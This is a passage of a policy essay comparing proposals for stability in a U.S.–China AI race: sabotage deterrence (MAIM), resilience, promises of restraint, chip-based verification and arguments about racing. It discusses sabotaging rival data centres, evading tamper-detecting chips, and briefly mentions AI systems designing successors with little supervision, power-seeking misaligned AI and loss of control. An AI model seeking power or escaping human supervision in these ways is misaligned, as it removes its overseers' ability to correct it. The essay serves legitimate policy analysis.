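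AI has already contributed to a comparable intelligence mistake. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The article's title overstates the incident, since a plan to stop one ship is far from a war. But the purpose of a training run is much harder to check than a ship's cargo.

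Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose that states learn to verify where advanced chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres. They argue that governments will not hurry to build these verification systems without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would provide.

They are right that MAIM does not create the uncertainty. But a government with a declared policy of sabotage, and agencies ready to carry it out, could act on a false alarm more quickly than one that had to improvise. The inspections they propose would make MAIM safer, but the threat of sabotage would begin before inspectors had any access.

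### Where the line is

AI progress includes no event as unmistakable as an incoming missile. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. A rival that tolerated a project with 100,000 chips would find it hard to justify attacking one with 110,000, and could face the same choice again a few months later.

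Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge number of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help. They distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people. But the change may be gradual. A laboratory might automate 80 per cent of its research, then 90, then 97, and keep a few people to approve the results, so that its government could truthfully say the research was not fully autonomous.

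David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If a rival needed six weeks to detect a recursion and another six to decide and act, it would have nine months to spare in a year-long recursion. In a three-week recursion, the rival would still be gathering evidence when the recursion ended. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might then need to draw the line earlier to leave a wider margin, but an earlier line would also cover more harmless projects.

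They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. No rival knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and none seems eager to test the limit. Delaney likewise notes that NATO has never specified what a Russian drone must do before an ally shoots it down, yet the risk still restrains Russia.

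These examples show that a vague threat can deter. But the American threat is meant to discourage attacks on infrastructure, which might include data centres, so it could restrain the saboteur as much as the state that is racing. Ambiguity is also less of a problem when the forbidden act is rare. States seldom destroy each other's power grids, but every leading AI company is constantly trying to improve its models.

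If talks fail to make a line clear, Hendrycks and Khoja expect the milder forms of sabotage to convey it. This conflicts with their point that MAIM does not depend on attribution. A training run that fails for no obvious reason may discourage its owner, but the owner cannot learn from the failure which activity a rival objects to. Iran's engineers, for example, at first blamed their own machines for what Stuxnet did. Sabotage meant as a warning has to be recognisable, which makes it more likely to provoke a reply.

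### Whether the threat is credible

Within days of MAIM's publication, three RAND researchers examined it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Their central objection, which Mazarr restates in the later essay, is that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

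Hendrycks and Khoja think a saboteur would have an easier task. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but the work would be slow and would set back their research.

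Sabotage can succeed even if it is incomplete, whereas a single submarine that survived a disarming nuclear strike might be disastrous. Suppose a country's ten largest sites hold 60 per cent of its computing power and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of disabling each. On average, the attacker would remove 48 per cent of the total, which could seriously delay a project even if hundreds of smaller sites survived.

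In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that deterrence could slow AI but probably not halt it, because progress in algorithms and hardware does not depend on particular data centres. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a project that lost half its computing power would make up the loss in under eight months, and one that lost 90 per cent would do so in about two years. They also expect important projects to become better protected, perhaps with AI systems that find and fix their own security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, the threat would depend on missiles alone.

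Pimpale argues that sabotage can help a lagging state only if it comes early, because once the lead is large, the leader will already have trained very capable systems. But early on, the evidence of danger is weakest and an attack is hardest to justify.

Even effective sabotage might not deter. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, since neither gets superintelligence, so it may as well try. If success is worth 100 and the project costs 10, a state should race unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 per cent. If success is worth 1,000, that chance has to be above 99 per cent. Fear of a wider war could greatly lower the chance needed. If racing for the prize of 100 also carried an expected loss of 50 from escalation, a 40 per cent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter the state.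 But the saboteur would have to risk the same war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state that races anyway. The racing state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, others would know that its intentions were hostile. These benefits are real, but slowing a race and learning about it falls short of the paper's original promise of deterring one.

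The saboteur must also be willing to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, which would protect data centres without physical fortification. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article calls such a promise "effective hardening" and accepts it as a plausible but destabilising option.

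### The hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues worry most that MAIM might work well enough for both sides to believe in it. Each side would then study the other's research with near-paranoid attention, because missing the critical moment could be fatal. Mazarr quotes their warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Arnold describes a version of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which a state considers attacking first because it thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence. The attack it fears might come even if it had no plan to attack anyone. The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race it was supposed to slow, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals act may be able to prevent them from acting.

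Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from building superintelligence itself. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it thought it had no milder way to stop its rivals. If such states had milder options and explained in advance how they would use them, war should be less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject Rehman and colleagues' charge that threatening sabotage is coercive. They see the state that seeks total dominance as the coercive one, and sabotage as self-defence.

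MAIM reduces the danger if leaders would otherwise drift into a preventive war, because it gives them several options short of war. But if they would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, it gives them a reason to attack. Mazarr thinks the second case is closer to the truth, since superintelligence will probably arrive through many uneven steps and give no state a sudden chance to dominate.

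An escalation ladder also requires time between steps. A state that believes it has a year to act can start with a minor disruption and wait for a response, but one that believes it has two weeks may go straight to the most destructive step available because it expects no other chance. The ladder is therefore most useful when AI progress is slow, which is also when rivals can keep up more easily and have less need for sabotage.

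### Effects on the safety of AI

MAIM could also change the kind of AI that states build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the possibility that a long period of mutual threats would make misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, more likely. States would want systems that favoured their own side, policed rivals and resisted them by any means short of escalation. Training AI to prevail over a powerful adversary might encourage it to seek power in general, and it would be learning to work against a large part of the world's population.

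They are unsure how much this matters, because states would train AI to serve their own interests under any regime. MAIM could also allow more time for research on controlling AI, and they cannot say which effect would be larger. They are similarly unsure about nuclear escalation, since a race without deterrence would carry that risk too.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly address the argument about adversarial training, but they argue that a recursion would raise the risk of humans losing control, because AI systems would design their successors with little supervision. If the threat of sabotage kept states from starting a recursion, it would remove one important source of misalignment, even if it made another somewhat worse. The benefit would be smaller if developers responded by doing the same research in secret, where fewer outsiders could check its safety.

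### Delaney's estimate

Delaney puts numbers on the forecast, assuming that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur. The argument has three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. Given that, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

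Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The figures are Delaney's personal judgements. The first is below 100 per cent partly because many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so American success might take them by surprise. The second reflects how hard it would be for a government to take such a drastic step, even if it made strategic sense. The third assumes that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China.

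The table shows how the result changes if each figure is lower or higher by 20 percentage points.

| Figure changed | 20 points lower | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose its power | 18% | 32% |
| China attacks effectively | 17% | 34% |
| The United States backs down | 17% | 34% |
| All three | 8% | 58% |

No single change of this size brings the result to 50 per cent. But a slight difference in confidence about every step could determine whether someone thinks the forecast more likely right than wrong or dismisses it.

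Delaney treats the three steps as "largely independent". The multiplication does not require independence, because the second and third figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. Those conditional figures are hard to estimate because, as Delaney notes, China's decision to attack depends on how it expects the United States to respond.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down if attacked, and that China can tell whether it would. China attacks 90 per cent of the time if it expects the United States to back down and 15 per cent of the time if it expects resistance. Overall, China still attacks 60 per cent of the time, but the United States now backs down after nine in ten attacks. The final result rises from 25 to about 38 per cent. The steps could also be linked in the other direction. A six-month delay might require physical attacks, which would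 probably anger Americans more than a computer intrusion and make them less willing to back down.

The definitions cause a further problem. Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, and the chance of reaching it is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6). The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17 per cent of cases, China has seriously damaged American AI projects and the United States refuses to give way. That is the most dangerous outcome in the calculation, and on Delaney's figures it is two-thirds as likely as success.

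The calculation also leaves out the case in which MAIM works best, where the United States holds back because it fears sabotage. China would then have no need to attack, so the second step would not occur. Delaney recognises that a government might choose not to race for this reason but gives no separate figure. The 25 per cent is therefore a better estimate of whether sabotage would force a retreat than of whether the threat of sabotage would deter a race.

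### Revisions, and the response of governments

Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 essay makes a more modest claim for MAIM than the original paper did. It calls the current situation "unstructured preemption", which states would have to turn into stable deterrence through communication and verification. It presents MAIM as a temporary arrangement until states can agree on something more reliable, and it no longer relies on the nuclear parallel. Khoja wrote that their essay perhaps made the case for AI deterrence better than the original paper had.

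No government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM by name, but American policy in 2026 has mostly run contrary to it. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes President Trump's summary of that policy as "Whoever wins AI wins." The Common Dreams opinion article *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* notes that an executive order of November 2025 compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project, and contrasts this with the warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that an open bid for a monopoly would provoke sabotage. A rival could read slogans about winning as proof that the government is seeking sole control of superintelligence, although they don't prove it.

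Some American researchers want to deter sabotage rather than accept it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a strategy for this a significant gap. It recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. The detailed plans would stay largely secret, and the public version would be deliberately less specific. If such a policy worked, it would weaken the threat MAIM depends on.

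China has given no clear sign of accepting the idea either. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage soon. They saw the competition as gradual and thought that spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. If Chinese leaders agree, Delaney's 70 per cent is too high for now. But the fear in Chinese military studies that American AI could expose China's missiles suggests that the right figure could rise.

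Red lines have attracted more interest than sabotage. In September 2026, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, urged Trump and Xi Jinping to agree at their planned Washington summit to strictly contain AI models that improve themselves. This is close to the line that Hendrycks and Khoja would draw at recursion, but the two governments would set it together. The editorial proposes safety audits and shared early warning to support it, and does not mention attacks on data centres.

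## Proposals based on resilience, restraint and agreement

MAIM would keep AI projects vulnerable so that rivals could sabotage them. Other proposals try to make an attack less attractive without that threat. In the first section's inequality, a state attacks when *pV − c − qR* is greater than *W*, the payoff it expects from holding back. Resilience lowers the left side, because a victim that can absorb the first blow reduces *p*, the attack's chance of success, and can still retaliate. Restraint raises *W* by making second place less frightening. A verified agreement also raises *W*, because it makes a rival less likely to get far ahead in secret.

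### Surviving the first blow

In Cold War usage, a force could "ride out" an attack if it could absorb the first blow and still retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race between states that believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, so that an attack would do less to disrupt its progress. It would also develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

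Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues names several ways to make an attack on an AI project look unlikely to succeed, such as hardening infrastructure and concealing facilities. These measures work even if the victim never learns who attacked, which matters because an attacker might use hacking, sabotage or assassination.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, set out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is called Resilient Equilibrium and has four elements:

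1. Restraint and reassurance: the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. Intelligence: the United States would learn as much as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and would get better at identifying attackers.
3. Investment: it would keep developing and applying AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
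4. Resilience: it would prepare both its AI infrastructure and society as a whole to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr considers the fourth element the most important. Under it, the United States would hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and build spares. It would also protect essential services, greatly improve cybersecurity, train the public and practise working with damaged systems.

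Dispersing data centres can limit how much computing power a country loses in an attack. Suppose a country has ten data centres of equal size, and an attacker can strike eight of them with an 80 per cent chance of disabling each. On average, the country loses 64 per cent of its computing power. If it had spread the same capacity evenly over 40 sites, the same attack would disable 16 per cent on average. As with backup communications, dispersal helps much less if all 40 sites share a software flaw.

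Both proposals draw on the work of Wohlstetter and others on forces that can survive an attack. Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so that no attacker could expect to use superintelligence against it without being punished. But a data centre that survives an attack cannot retaliate the way a surviving submarine can, so protecting AI projects mainly discourages preventive attacks on them. To discourage a decisive first use, a state must also protect its weapons, communications and essential services.

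### Why resilience is a hedge

Resilience is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Suppose a government can spend 10 units on either racing or resilience. Racing brings a benefit of 60 if AI advances quickly and nothing if it advances slowly. Resilience brings 40 if AI advances quickly, because it discourages an attack, and 15 if it advances slowly, because it still limits the damage from crime, accidents and ordinary cyberattacks. After subtracting the cost, racing gains 50 if AI advances quickly and loses 10 if it advances slowly, while resilience gains 30 or 5. Racing is better on average only if the chance of fast progress is above about 43 per cent. A government that cannot estimate that chance may prefer resilience because it gains something in either case.

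In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related argument that resilience is a competitive advantage. Countries are competing over the long run for net benefits, the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures should be expected in complex, tightly connected systems. A country that recovers quickly from such failures could therefore overtake one with slightly better models. Giving defenders early access to new models, as some AI companies now do, is a small-scale resilience policy.

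However, a hedge against fast progress must be ready in time. If AI advances before the government has finished its work, resilience might bring only 10 instead of 40, and racing would then be better if the chance of fast progress were above about 23 per cent. A state also cannot harden itself against a weapon nobody has thought of. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the current American defence programme, designed before capable AI existed, cannot protect the country by itself. It proposes combining stronger versions of existing systems with entirely new kinds of defence, and making the national nuclear laboratories agile enough to help. AGI Rideout tries to solve the same problem by developing countermeasures as new threats appear, but these may come too late if the first use of a weapon settles the contest.

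Mazarr again answers that progress will be too gradual and uneven for such a moment. Discoveries will need testing and factories will need building, so many advantages will take years to have an effect. Mazarr expects the more immediate danger to be a series of separate attacks and accidents, few of them caused by a great power, and threatening China's data centres would do nothing to prevent these.

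Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold that forced a state to face the possibility of strategic defeat could change all this. Leaders could also act on a mistaken belief in such a threshold, but Mazarr thinks they will probably see that change is gradual and uneven, and be calmed by it. That may be too hopeful, given how many Chinese military researchers already fear that American AI will expose China's missiles. AGI Rideout depends less on Mazarr's forecast.

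### Whether hardening looks like preparation to strike

A state that moves its people into shelters may be afraid of an attack or may be planning one. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a study that uses building bomb shelters as an example of how a state can signal that it is willing to fight, because shelters would reduce its losses in a war.

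Ellsberg's critical risk, *F/S*, shows which kinds of protection should worry a rival. *F* is what a state loses if it strikes first, and *S* is what it loses if it is struck first.

| What the state protects | *F* | *S* | Its threshold for striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Its people, equally well in both cases | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Its people, mainly against a weakened reply | 40 | 90 | 0.44 |

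Protection that halves every loss does not change a state's threshold for striking first. Protection is dangerous when it works much better against a damaged enemy than against one at full strength, as missile defence does in Kent's examples. Protecting retaliatory forces raises the rival's threshold, as submarines did in Ellsberg's account.

A government that wants resilience without alarming anyone should therefore start with its retaliatory forces and with dangers that other countries share, such as pandemics and flaws in widely used software. Timing also matters, because evacuating cities during a crisis looks like preparation for war in a way that protecting power stations over ten years does not. Mazarr's plan combines resilience with public promises and greater openness partly to avoid alarming rivals, though a rival that distrusts the promises may still object to the shelters.

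Supporters of MAIM would object to hardening. If a state hides and protects its AI projects well enough, a frightened rival can no longer use the milder forms of sabotage and may see no choice except war or submission. Mazarr replies that MAIM-style attacks are impractical anyway. If so, hardening removes few of the rival's options but also adds little protection.

### Promising not to use a lead

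In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest consider a harder case, in which the United States may actually gain a decisive strategic advantage. They ask how the country could convince other states that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival. They aim to protect the United States from a preventive war, and any benefit to its adversaries is a side effect.

Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A state that becomes dominant has less reason to keep its word, which is the commitment problem described earlier. The people in charge may also be replaced, or become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

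Patell and Guest adapt a standard model of signalling to this situation. Suppose each side would lose 100 from a preventive war. The leading state's rival does not know whether the leading state is restrained and would gain nothing by dominating it, or aggressive and would gain 500.

The leader cannot show good faith by paying a large sum in advance. A restrained leader would pay up to 100 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 600, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to gain 500. The restrained leader would therefore refuse any payment large enough for the aggressive one to refuse. Payments that the leader must make later, whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

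A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise can work if it is at least 500. Both types of leader would then agree to the penalty and keep the promise, so the rival would be safe without learning which type it faced. But the penalty has to grow with the prize, because a penalty of 500 would restrain nobody if AI made trampling worth 5,000. Commitment is therefore hardest when the expected advantage is greatest, which is also when the rival most needs reassurance.

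The usual penalties for breaking a promise to an adversary are small. American voters might not punish a president for it, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need those dealings.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

These results describe the worst case. A real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would use it to dominate others.

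Suppose that losing its sovereignty would harm the rival by 1,000 units and that preventive war would still harm it by 100. It should refrain from war as long as it puts the chance of losing its sovereignty at no more than 10 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it must be at least 90 per cent confident in American restraint. But if it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, the advantage is only 25 per cent likely, and the rival can tolerate a 40 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it. If the rival also expects to catch up within a few years, the American promise of restraint needs to hold only until then.

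Patell and Guest therefore think a package of fairly modest measures could be enough. The president could make public pledges and appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could tighten its control over the use of force and over secret weapons programmes.

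One earlier bill would have required the president to consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. A disarming strike by autonomous weapons could fall outside that definition, because it could be over in an hour and involve no troops. A new law would also need to address covert action, because current law allows a president to delay telling the congressional intelligence committees about an operation.

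Announcing new limits on secret AI weapons could also suggest that such weapons are close, which could speed up the race or even provoke the attack the limits were meant to prevent. Patell and Guest accept this risk but think the benefit outweighs it, because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive capability.

### Deposits, shields and kill switches

For a rival that remained afraid, Patell and Guest consider three stronger mechanisms, all of them speculative.

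One proposal is escrow, in which the United States would leave something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. Proponents consider such deposits among the more promising signals because the penalty is material and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Money would be a poor deposit, since a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. They suggest computer chips in another country, which Americans could use remotely and the host could seize or destroy. They also mention prized historical artefacts, because AI cannot make more of them. A dominant state might take its deposit back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

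The second is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's work in the 1980s. The rival would have to be able to confirm that the limits were real, that nobody could trigger the weapon by faking an attack, and that most of the American arsenal had such limits. A simpler version limits where a weapon can go, and Patell and Guest imagine a missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace. Such a missile could not retaliate against that rival either, so geographical limits suit interceptors better than second-strike forces.

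The third proposal is automatic degradation. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to important American military data centres. The United Nations arrangement that could restore sanctions on Iran without a new vote is a partial precedent. But a rival that faked evidence of a first strike could disable American forces just before attacking them. A state could also build new systems without the switch.

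In theory, the most convincing promise would be one the United States could not break, for instance because its AI systems would refuse to help. But no developer can yet make a model refuse reliably. AI could also speed up research that later produced a weapon, even if the model would refuse to design one. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the strongest mechanisms today, and are not sure it should. A rival that learned it could extract promises by threatening war might also ask for more than respect for its sovereignty.

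Prize-sharing, the remedy from Tan's model, depends on the same kind of promise.

### Checking an agreement through the chips

Each side of an agreement to limit AI development needs a way to verify that the other is complying. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing a second processor in a tamper-resistant case with each AI chip to monitor how the chip is used. This processor could prove to outsiders that a training run had followed agreed rules, or block a run that broke them.

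A state would trust this only if it was sure its rival had not hidden a way around it. Suspicion would be natural, since many people believe the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie describe several solutions. Rival countries could design the processor together and justify each choice to one another. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Each bloc could also build the cases that protect the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Adding the second processor might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent.

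An international body would then oversee production. Each bloc would keep someone at the factories, and inspectors would test a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a government tampered with *n* devices, the chance that at least one ended up in the sample would be

*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

| Tampered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
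| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would therefore be good at catching a state that wanted thousands of tampered chips for a secret training run, but would do little to stop one from copying a finished model out of the system, because one compromised device might be enough. Random distribution of the chips, factory cameras and tamper-proof packaging would add protection, and national intelligence agencies would look for violations as they do with nuclear programmes.

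### What the chips cannot show

A monitored chip provides no evidence about chips outside the system. A state could manufacture powerful chips in secret or stockpile older ones that lack the second processor. The international body would therefore keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Aarne and Petrie accept that the registry would miss small amounts of computing power, but expect the system to cover the most powerful models.

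Verification of limits on chips may work only for a time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and the number falls by two-thirds every year. After five years it would need about 400, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. The states could lower the legal limit as methods improved, but they would then have to monitor far more buildings, most of them harmless.

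Inspectors could not determine intentions from the chips either. Someone might later use a model from a permitted training run to help design a weapon. A model could also be altered after an inspector had approved it, since anyone with a copy of its parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

AI arms control is also politically difficult. Vaynman and Volpe, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets. This could make military deployments less ambiguous, but it would not resolve rivals'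 greatest fear, that a laboratory could develop superintelligence as a civilian product and give it to the armed forces later.

The case for hardware guarantees also depends on when they become available. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a 2025 estimate that the technology might still need several years of development. An agreement reached before then would have to rely on older methods, such as counting data centres by satellite.

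### Whether dispersal defeats verification

Mazarr wants to hide and disperse AI infrastructure, which conflicts with inspectors' need for a list of it. A complete list would also help an attacker choose targets, and a state that kept its sites secret to protect them would look much like one that was cheating.

Efforts to make AI infrastructure resilient conflict most with verification when they rely on concealment. A state can strengthen buildings, add spare power supplies and defend its networks without hiding anything. It can also spread monitored chips over many sites, as long as each chip still sends data on its use. The Cold War offers a partial model, since the superpowers agreed to limit the launch tubes on their missile submarines without revealing where the submarines patrolled. Similarly, a state might declare how many chips it has and prove how it uses them while keeping some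 locations secret.

The comparison with submarines is inexact because satellites can count submarines in port but may never detect a hidden data centre. States that wanted both resilience and verification would do better to conceal their retaliatory forces and leave their largest AI projects open to inspection.

### Where talks stand

Governments are discussing something much less demanding. On November 30, 2026, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

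The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the talks could at least include the two states that matter most. But independent checks could range from auditing a company's safety reports to inspecting its chips, and a rival would learn much about a secret race only from checks like chip inspections. Rendall and colleagues suggest a more modest first step, which is to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

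### Hurrying through the dangerous period

Sarah Kreps argues in the Kreps and colleagues collection that reaching AGI sooner could make the world safer. In Kreps's view, the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and red lines. The longer that period lasts, the more chances for a fatal mistake. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other.

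Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, since it could simulate a crisis and warn leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade or who would suffer from sanctions. Rival governments would keep their own systems but could agree on common assumptions and formats to make their forecasts easier to compare. If both sides expected the same consequences from a move, each would be less likely to misread the other.

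Whether a shorter period before AGI is safer depends on how dangerous each year is. Suppose the chance of war is 2 per cent in each year before AGI. The total chance is then about 33 per cent over 20 years and about 18 per cent over ten. But if hurrying doubles the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total over ten years is about 34 per cent, roughly the same as over 20 years at the lower rate. The calculation leaves out any danger from AGI once it exists.

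Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying seemed likely to save many years of ambiguity. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on them, better and more cheaply. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If AGI is only a year or two away, hurrying can remove very little ambiguity, but it still leaves less time for safety work.

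The historical comparison also has a weakness. The crises over Berlin and Cuba came after the United States had acquired the bomb, and most came after the Soviet Union had too, so acquiring the technology did not end the uncertainty. Survivable forces and better communication did more to reduce it, and both took years to build.

Kreps assumes that governments will be able to estimate their rivals' progress from published tests, the scale of training runs and the computing power in use. This is the most doubtful part of the argument, because states in a race have strong reasons for secrecy. Kreps acknowledges that a state which disclosed its progress could lose ground to one that did not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. The proposed remedy is to build transparency in small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and energy use. Those steps would be valuable at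 any pace of development, so they support the case for verification more than the case for speed.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They warn that the United States could lose a race it had helped to start, or that the race could lead to war. A third, new danger is that states in a hurry may build a superintelligence nobody can control, in which case every state loses. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

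Brundage provides some evidence that competition is already making developers less careful. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testing before a release lasted days or weeks in 2025, but in 2023 companies sometimes held models back for months. Better testing methods may explain some of the change, but companies still released models with known problems.

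Aschenbrenner has argued that a clear American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it to solve control problems. Rendall and colleagues object that seeking such a lead could provoke a war, and that an American government might not use it for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

They also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has been inconsistent by allowing some sales of advanced chips to China. But China could feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

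The most serious objection is that China may be racing in secret, or may begin to, in which case American caution would let it take the lead. Public behaviour is weak evidence against this, since a state with a secret programme would also say little about it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states could verify limits on AI or would accept the necessary monitoring. They therefore put more weight on researching how to control AI and sharing the results, a policy that does not depend on China's intentions. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States took a similar approach during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

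Sharing safety research could make a rival more willing to deploy its system, because in Tan's model a safer system is worth deploying for a smaller prize. Sharing is still a good idea if the rival was likely to deploy anyway, since it lowers the chance of catastrophe. The case for it is weaker if the danger had been deterring the rival, or if the main fear is what the rival would do with a system it controlled.

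The proposals can be combined, but they depend on different assumptions about how fast AI progresses, what rivals can observe and how much they must trust each other.

| Proposal | Speed of AI progress | What rivals must be able to observe | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | Any, if the protection is ready in time | That an attack would probably fail | Little |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Gradual and uneven | Each other's general progress, and who carried out an attack | Some, in promises not to attack AI projects |
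| *Demonstrating Restraint* | A sudden lead is possible, but promises are easier to believe if rivals doubt it will come or last | Laws, deposits and limits on weapons and AI systems | A great deal, unless the penalties are very large |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Slow enough to design and install the chips | Registered chips, and any large stock of unregistered ones | Little in the rival's word, but much in the shared design and the inspectors |
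| AI cartel (Vaynman and Volpe) | Not specified | Whether an AI system is military or civilian | Some, among the member states and companies |
| Reaching AGI sooner (Kreps) | 15 to 30 years to AGI, with room to hurry | Test results, training runs and computing power | Moderate, in rivals' disclosures |
| Avoiding a race (Rendall and colleagues) | Possibly very fast | Whether the rival is racing | Some for mutual restraint, little for sharing safety research |
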